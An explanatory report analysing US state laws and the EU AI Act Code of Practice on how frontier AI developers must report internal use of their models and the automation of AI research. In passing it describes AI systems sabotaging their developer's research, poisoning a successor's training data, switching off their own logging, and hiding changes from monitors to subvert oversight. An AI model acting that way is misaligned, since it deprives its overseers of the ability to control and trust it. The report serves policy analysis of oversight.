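# Legal duties to report internal AI use, and what they reveal about the automation of AI research

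## What is internal AI use, and what would outsiders need to know about it?

Internal AI use, also called internal deployment, is a company's use of an AI model it developed, whether or not it ever releases that model. The leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often use new models internally before releasing them to customers. A growing part of that use is for AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing training data for the next model. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules under which developers report some information about their internal use. It is much less clear whether outsiders could tell from these reports how much of AI research AI now does.

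Internal use starts when a working model does jobs for the staff of the company that developed it. It differs from training, in which the company adjusts the model on large amounts of data until it performs well, and from release, which gives outsiders access, though the three overlap in time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes it from development, where a tool exists but does no operational work yet. Among other writers, some count only models that outsiders cannot use, while others count any use by the developer. The wider sense suits the subject better, because a model can keep speeding up its developer's research after customers gain access.

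The line between internal use and training has blurred because models now help to train other models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have built alone. This work was both internal use of existing models and part of training new ones, which matters for any rule that exempts research.

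### How internal models differ from released ones

An internal model may be stronger than the public ones because it is newer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the governance of internal deployment, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies developing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that their developers appear to have used before release. Some models may never be released. Toner and colleagues add that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if its lead over competitors depends on automating research.

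Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. A released model is normally trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, as Kwon and Casper explain, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The company knows who its users are and accepts some risk in exchange for performance. Permissions differ even more. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools) might read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. So outsiders may learn rather little about the internal version from safety tests of the released one, even when both come from the same underlying model.

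Outsiders also see very little evidence of internal use. After a release, customers complain, academics test the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. None of this happens when only employees can use the model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where the regulator sees trial protocols and results before a drug goes on sale. A reactor is a fixed object, whereas a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools, with no launch date to prompt a new review.

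### Research automation, speed-up and recursive self-improvement

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering that people used to do. The engineering includes writing code, monitoring experiments, fixing bugs and building datasets. The research includes proposing hypotheses, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas should get computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes degrees of automation, from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process.

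The speed-up is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it. It is easy to confuse with how much code a company writes or how productive its staff feel. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why these measures can differ. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding makes up half of research and AI makes it eight times faster, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed of research.

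The eight comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, which reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has argued that this does not amount to eight times as much research when other work is the bottleneck, though colleagues there dispute his modelling. Specialists also disagree about how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the requirement at about fivefold, an eighth of Anthropic's estimate, if productivity means how fast the staff can work.

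Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with little or no human work. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet." Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report disagreed about what lies ahead. In one view, each improvement speeds up the next until capabilities grow explosively. In another, research becomes fully automatic but the returns shrink and progress levels off. Others expected tasks that are hard to automate to slow progress, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. One finding was that evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance. For example, when a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics take this as a limit on its intelligence, while optimists blame poor software that someone will soon fix.

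Even if the data might not settle the argument, a government could want it early, partly because bad outcomes could arrive with little outward warning. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. Automation could also leave people with less understanding of how companies build new models, and less time to react to dangerous abilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, add a concern about power, since a company far ahead of the public could gain large economic or even cyber advantages. Automation might also make oversight easier in some ways, because AI agents leave detailed logs and AI tools can help people check work. But deliberately pacing automated AI development would require measuring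 it, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such pacing.

By late 2026, the automation of AI research was well advanced but incomplete. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, reported that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, and that none of the measured work ran entirely without people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate.

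### Seven facts an outsider would need

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking research automation. Lists by Toner and colleagues and by Fist and colleagues overlap with theirs. Combined, the three lists reduce to about seven facts.

1. Which unreleased models are in use. A company could keep a dated list of its internal models and report how far the best of them outscores the best released one. Toner and colleagues rate this gap as one of the easier things to collect. It can mislead, because a release may wait on safety tests or a shortage of chips, so a wide gap need not mean fast research. The list itself may go stale if the models on it keep changing.

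2. The share of research work that AI does. The usual figure is the share of code, which had reached 80 percent of Anthropic's production code by June 2026, as Stan reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026). It is a poor guide, because AI makes low-value code cheap. An analyst at Redwood Research guessed that even at 90 percent, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Anthropic's 26 percent comes from a better method. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and graded each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude did the grading, however, so the measure depends on the judgement of the system under study.

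3. The speed-up. One approach is to ask staff. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers. Another approach tracks how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed test score. That captures progress directly but not its cause, which may be better data or larger training runs.

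4. Ability on research tasks. Benchmarks can give early warning, since a model must be able to do a job before a company hands the job over. Most of them cover software engineering, and their tasks are tidier than real research. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or for setting strategy in January 2026, so the most telling results might come only shortly before full automation. Fist and colleagues describe an Anthropic trial on an open safety problem in which its models achieved a 97 percent improvement, against 23 percent for human researchers with similar time. There were only two humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

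5. The autonomy and permissions that AI systems have. A company could list which actions its agents may take without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Chan and colleagues think this fairly feasible, because anyone who runs agents must already make these decisions. Written permissions may not match practice, though. Managers can grant exceptions freely, and a human approval may be one careless click. Surveys about AI's part in major decisions would help, but researchers have reputational reasons to play it down.

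6. The computing power that goes to AI-run research. Useful figures include the split between internal use and service to customers, and the ratio of experiments that AI designed to those that people designed. Toner and colleagues suggest that this ratio would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research judgement. A simpler figure is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. Any of these can move for unrelated reasons, such as a change in chip prices or a surge in customers. Companies also guard this information closely, because it tells rivals what resources they have.

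7. How much people review, and what has gone wrong. Companies could record what share of AI-written work a person checked, how many defects turned up and how late. They could also count attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Anthropic's figures, as IT之家 relates them, give an idea of the scale: monitoring software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A low incident count is ambiguous, since it may reflect well-behaved agents or monitoring that misses things. One partial remedy is to instruct a model to misbehave in a controlled test and see whether the usual checks catch it.

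Each of these numbers would be of little use alone. The meaning of a rise in AI's part in major decisions, for example, depends on whether defects are rising or falling. Most of the figures also describe the past, and nearly all would come from the companies, which might understate automation for fear of intervention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it is hard to say at what value risk becomes excessive, and notes that Anthropic has published metrics without proposing thresholds that would trigger limits.

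According to Fist and colleagues, no rule requires disclosure of the vast majority of this information. Three legal regimes partly cover internal use. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires a similar summary and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, mainly when they place the model on the market.

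## What must developers report to California and New York about their own use of their models?

California wrote its reporting duty first, and New York copied most of the wording. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. Four of the law's provisions affect internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that covers it, send the state summaries of any assessment of its risks, report certain incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A fifth provision requires a transparency report, but only once the model is available to outsiders.

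### Which companies and which dangers the law covers

The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it. The law firm Cooley makes this point about New York's nearly identical wording in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition applies whether or not a model is released, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of that size.

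Most of the duties about internal use fall on large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report when they release a model. A lab that kept all its models for itself and lived on investors' money would have little revenue, so it would not have to send the state any summaries, however capable its models were, unless a parent company's revenue put the group above the threshold. California also keeps no register of the companies the act covers, so the state has to identify them itself, as Kwon and Casper point out.

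Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident to which the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would contribute materially. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
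2. act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

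The word "use" brings internal use within this definition, and an internal research agent might well evade control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) identifies sabotage of the developer's own research as one of the main dangers, for example when a model poisons its successor's training data. It warns that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. Harm that builds up through small changes over a year fits awkwardly into a definition that requires a "single incident". The list of conduct does not include research automation, which limits what the summaries can show.

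### The published framework

A large developer's frontier AI framework is a public document that describes its approach to ten subjects, two of which directly concern internal use. Item 4 covers how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Item 10 covers how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, for example by switching off its own logging. Item 7, on protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, is also relevant because an internal model is worth stealing.

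The act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it depends on how long or how heavily the company has used the model, how deeply it has built the model into other systems, or how much staff rely on the results. Internal use usually grows gradually. A few researchers try a new model, it does well, and some weeks later much of the company's work runs through it. Under SB 53, the company decides when during those weeks item 4 starts to apply.

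The act also sets "no minimum standard" for the framework, as Delaney and colleagues observe, and they wrote their guide as a template partly to fill that gap. The developer must comply with whatever it writes or face a fine, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. For example, a company might promise to test every new internal model "when appropriate" rather than within a week, because the vaguer promise is much harder to break.

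A developer can later weaken the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also review the framework every year. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Does the law oblige anyone to make an assessment?

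Under section 22757.12(d) of the act, a single sentence, a large frontier developer that uses its own frontier models internally must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The developer must send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing. The summaries are confidential. The act doesn't list what a summary must contain or set a minimum length.

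Read alone, the sentence in subdivision (d) requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment but does not require it to make one. "Any" could mean "every", which would stop a company from sending only its most reassuring assessment, or it could mean "if there is one". On both readings, a company that has assessed nothing can send nothing without breaching subdivision (d). Most writers nevertheless treat the sentence as a plain duty to report. Kwon and Casper describe mandatory quarterly reporting, Delaney and colleagues write that developers must produce internal-use risk reports, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) refers to confidential quarterly reports that developers "are already required to produce".

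A duty to assess would have to come from elsewhere in the act, most likely from the framework requirement. The developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches the assessment of internal-use risk, and must then follow the approach it describes. If the framework commits the developer to assessing each new model before wide internal use, skipping the assessment would be a violation. Once the developer has made an assessment, subdivision (d) requires a summary of it.

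A developer might be able to comply by stating in its framework that it does not assess internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, says developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" allows a developer to answer no. But the committee had used the same phrase in July about a differently worded bill, so it looks more like a stock summary than a considered reading of this clause.

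A court would probably not accept a blank report. The act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no means of assessing internal risk would hardly qualify. Legislators would also have had little reason to set a three-month schedule if they thought developers might never have anything to send. Finally, the act requires that it be construed liberally to achieve its purposes.

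California might have to accept a report with little in it. SB 53 doesn't specify how often a developer must assess internal use, which models it must include or what tests it must run. If a developer's framework promised one assessment a year, the developer could have nothing new to summarise at three of the four quarterly dates. If the framework covered only "extensive" use, it would leave out the early weeks of a new model's use. So SB 53 seems to require a large developer to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but indirectly and largely on terms that the developer writes.

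A company probably owes a summary even when its assessment finds little risk. It might argue that, because a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", an assessment that found only an immaterial risk was not an assessment of *catastrophic* risk. This argument is weak because the section that sets up the submission channel refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which must include those that found very little.

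### Why a model kept inside produces no transparency report

The transparency report contains more public information about a particular model than any other document SB 53 requires. A developer must publish one before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a model throughout its research, and even give outside testers access, without having to publish a transparency report.

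According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, when it went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The act required no transparency report during those six weeks. Years before the act existed, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for even longer, roughly six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has since become shorter. But a company that permanently kept its best model to itself, to protect a lead in research, would never have to publish a transparency report for it.

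The same applies to modified models. A developer that retrains a released model on its private code and gives the stronger version only to its own staff has not deployed anything new. The developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require new disclosure, but this requirement covers only the transparency report, which is not due until the model is released.

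Even when a report is due, it need not contain much about internal use. Every frontier developer must list the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. An assessment might cover internal use, but none of the listed items requires a developer to disclose how long it had already been using the model, or for what.

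### Incidents, false statements and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident whether or not it has released the model. The act recognises four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
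4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a secret research model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. Only deception can qualify without injury, and it is also the kind that best fits internal use, where agents work under the developer's own monitoring. But the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, which is a demanding condition. If an agent hid a change from its monitor to finish a coding task, it would have deceived its developer outside a test, but the company could reasonably conclude that the risk had not materially increased.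 The company makes that judgement first, and the state receives no report if the company decides the condition was not met.

The form for reporting qualifying incidents must have a field for whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". This is the only place in the act where the state gets a yes or no answer about internal use, and it gets that answer only after an incident, within 15 days in most cases.

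Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it appears to cover the confidential summaries as well. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim gets no protection. Because the ban covers only these subjects, a company that played down how much of its research is done by AI would not obviously break it, unless the claim was part of a statement about catastrophic risk.

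False summaries would also be hard to catch. Kwon and Casper note that the state gets summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them. An insider would most likely have to expose a false summary, and the act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the codified penalty section, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The smallest company that could be fined, with revenue just above $500 million, would pay at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report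 incidents and publish information at release, but the section provides no fine for them.

### How the internal-use clause changed in drafting

The history of subdivision (d) helps explain its odd wording. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and convened a working group of experts to recommend an approach. The group's final report, of 17 June 2025, endorsed no bill but favoured "trust, but verify". SB 53 was then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments to it, based on the group's report, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amendments would require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property.

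Internal use entered the bill with those amendments, in a stronger form than in the final law. The Assembly committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), sets out the July text. A developer would have had to describe "the testing procedures" it would use to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and a schedule, "specified in days", for reporting the assessments. It would then have had to publish any such assessment on its website on that schedule. The words "any assessment" come from this draft, where they left a much smaller gap because the developer would already have committed publicly to tests and dates.

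Another draft went further and required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk "or dangerous capabilities" resulting from internal use, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The addition would have mattered because a company can find that a model can evade its control and still judge the overall risk to be small. The signed act requires developers to summarise assessments of risk, and a finding about capabilities alone may not count as one.

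By 5 September the bill was much narrower. The committee's September analysis lists the changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Developers would no longer have to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly, and would instead send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, and added the good-faith exception to the ban on false statements. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they resulted in harm. The new text also replaced the testing procedures with an "approach", and the public schedule with a written communication to Cal OES. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and others opposed it unless amended, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety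 Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The September text did add the incident form's field on internal use, which was not in the July version. There are also arguments for confidentiality. According to the act's findings, assessments of internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety. A company might also be franker in a private summary than in a document for its website. But the act doesn't require companies to be franker in exchange for confidentiality, and when legislators made the assessment private, they also replaced it with a summary.

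### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same text as California's law. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required yearly audits, set fines of up to $30 million and banned deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version that dropped the audits and the ban, cut the fines and adopted most of California's wording. This amendment also added the internal-use summary. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer owes New York a summary before then.

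In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a law of this type. The three differ on internal use as follows.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework on internal-use risk | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
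| Schedule for summaries | Three-monthly, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Three-monthly, or another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to | Three-monthly, or another reasonable schedule that the state agency agrees to |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

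The phrase "in detail" in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may matter because vagueness is the California framework's main weakness. In New York, a developer that publishes a vague framework might be fined for failing to publish a compliant one. New York's summary clause, like California's, refers to "any assessment", so the duty to assess depends on the framework in both states. Requiring more detail should make it harder for a developer to promise next to nothing.

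The summaries go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. This office could refuse to let a company report once a year instead of every quarter. In California, Cal OES could only object that the schedule was not "reasonable".

The office can also adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Cal OES can make rules only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The New York office could presumably define "extensive" internal use or prescribe what a summary must contain without waiting for new legislation. It may choose not to, and a developer could challenge a rule that departed far from the act's text.

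New York will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. Because the rule covers developing and operating models, a company that uses its models only internally must still file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not its models. Kwon and Casper say it contains no information about which systems a developer runs internally or how capable they are.

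New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This limit hardly matters for a released model, because New Yorkers will use it, but it might matter a good deal for an internal one. If a company trained a model elsewhere and only its San Francisco staff worked with it, the company could argue that the act did not yet apply to that model. A single team using it from a Manhattan office would probably defeat that argument. SB 53 has no express limit of this kind, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

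### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and its framework must cover the same items on extensive internal use and on models that circumvent oversight. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's, and the incident form has the same field for internal use.

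The Illinois act sets no later start date for the duty to send summaries, so that duty begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. During 2027, the act does not require developers to make the assessments they would have to summarise. This should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework for California and can send Illinois a summary of whatever they assess under it.

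Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly audit as the first such requirement in US law. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor to check its compliance with the section that covers both the framework and the internal-use summaries. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may require the work to be done on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Outsiders could then find out whether the developer made the assessments it promised in its framework and sent summaries of them to the state. But because the audit checks only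 compliance, a developer that promised very little would pass if it did what it promised.

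## What must developers tell the European Union, and does EU law reach a model that is never released?

Unlike the three state laws, the European Union's AI Act does not mention internal use. It grew out of EU product safety law, and its duties for AI models generally begin when a company supplies a model on the EU market. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, covers internal use and mentions the use of models to develop other models. A developer that has signed the Code and releases a model in Europe must therefore describe its internal use of that model to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether the developer has any duties to the EU for a model it never releases.

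### How the Code relates to the act

The act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

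Article 55 gives little detail on how to do any of this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies it in ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a company signs, the Commission concentrates on checking whether it keeps to the Code, and may reduce a fine to reflect what the company has done under the Code. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the act.

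Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, and xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for internal use.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55. Under the guidelines, a company in its position should report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. Meta may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how Meta works. But Meta has not promised to supply the facts about research use that the Code lists. The Commission could remove this difference between Meta and the Code's signatories by approving the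 Code in a formal legal act, which would give it general validity across the EU.

### What the Code requires about research automation

The Code's glossary defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory or by anyone else, so internal use counts. The word "model" generally includes the most advanced versions and versions with few or no safeguards. A company therefore could not leave out its researchers' helpful-only version just because customers get a more restricted one.

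Most of the relevant information goes into the Model Report, which a signatory gives the AI Office when it places a model on the market. Measure 7.1 requires a description of how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". None of the state laws covers research automation so directly. If a company had used a model to build practice environments for its successor, monitor other agents and grade test answers, the report would have to describe all three uses. But it would not have to quantify them, and a few general sentences might be enough. The measure also requires the company to describe the versions in use and how their safeguards and risks differ.

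Under Measure 7.3, the company must outline the methods and resources it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any other AI models or systems. It must also say how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their abilities and tendencies. If a company planned to let an internal agent run most of the model's further training, it would have to disclose that in this outline.

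This measure has a gap for entirely new models. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the main training run, which gives a model its general abilities) as the same model, so a successor that starts from a new run is a different model. The company must describe how "more advanced models" may differ from its current ones, but it must describe development methods only for "the model" being reported on. A cautious company could therefore say what it expects its next model to be able to do without saying how much of the development AI will do.

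Measure 7.5 also requires developers to report anything the AI Office needs to understand a material change in the overall risk. The examples include new ways of improving models, much more efficient designs, and written reasoning that people find harder to follow. The list is open, so a large enough rise in the speed of research would seem to qualify, although it is not among the examples. If an AI system invented a more efficient design, the developer would have to summarise the design, but nothing in this measure specifically requires it to disclose that an AI system invented it.

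### Research automation as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of systemic risk, alongside a model's ability to improve itself and to evade human oversight. Signatories must consider these sources when they identify the risks a model poses, but the appendix does not oblige them to treat research automation as a risk in its own right.

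Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Research automation is covered under loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-improvement and a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes. A company that tests research ability as part of this assessment must put all relevant results in the Model Report, with comparisons to human performance where these apply and at least five random samples of the model's work from each test.

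The case for reporting would be weaker if research became much faster while people stayed in control. The Code gives concentration of power as an example of a risk that signatories should consider when they compile their lists, which is close to Fist and colleagues' worry about a company getting far ahead of everyone else. But a company has more freedom to conclude that its model doesn't pose this systemic risk than it has with the four compulsory risks.

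The Code also restricts conduct. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a change in who has access. The start of internal use would be an obvious trigger point, but the Code does not require it. Signatories normally have to complete the full assessment only before release, so a company could use a model internally for months after running only the lighter tests and finding that it passed.

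### Forecasts and early notices

The Code requires one forecast that could bear directly on research automation. A signatory's safety framework must divide each of the four compulsory risks into tiers, which are measurable levels of model ability much like the capability thresholds in companies' existing policies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain its assumptions.

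The wording refers to when the company will *have* such a model, not when it will release one, so an internal model would count. Whether the forecast is about research automation depends on how the company defines its tiers. Anthropic has used a threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. If it used the same definition for a loss-of-control tier, its framework would have to include a forecast of research automation, with dates and reasons. The Code would also let it define the tiers by a model's ability to escape monitoring, in which case the forecast would be about that ability instead.

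Article 52 of the act itself imposes a separate duty to notify the Commission, so this duty applies to Meta as well as to the signatories. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Because large training runs need planning, under the guidelines companies should estimate the total compute before the main run starts and notify the Commission then if the estimate meets the threshold. The AI Office could therefore learn of a model before it has been trained, and long before any customer uses it.

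In the notice, the company gives its estimate of the computing operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it calculated the number. It does not have to say what it expects the model to do or who will use it. A company might argue that it owes no notice for a model it never plans to release, because the act defines a provider of a model as someone who places it on the market.

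### The arguments over scope

The dispute depends on the distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model plus the software that lets it do things, such as an interface, tools and permissions. The act applies to companies that place either on the EU market. It also applies to companies that "put into service" a system, which includes supplying it for their "own use in the Union". The act has no matching phrase for models.

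Supporters of coverage can make several arguments because an internal research agent is an AI system. A company that gives the agent to its staff in the EU is arguably putting it into service for its own use. The act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system in a professional role, and to companies elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, also considers whether "placing on the market" could include internal use, since the definition requires only commercial activity, not a sale. He doubts this reading because it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

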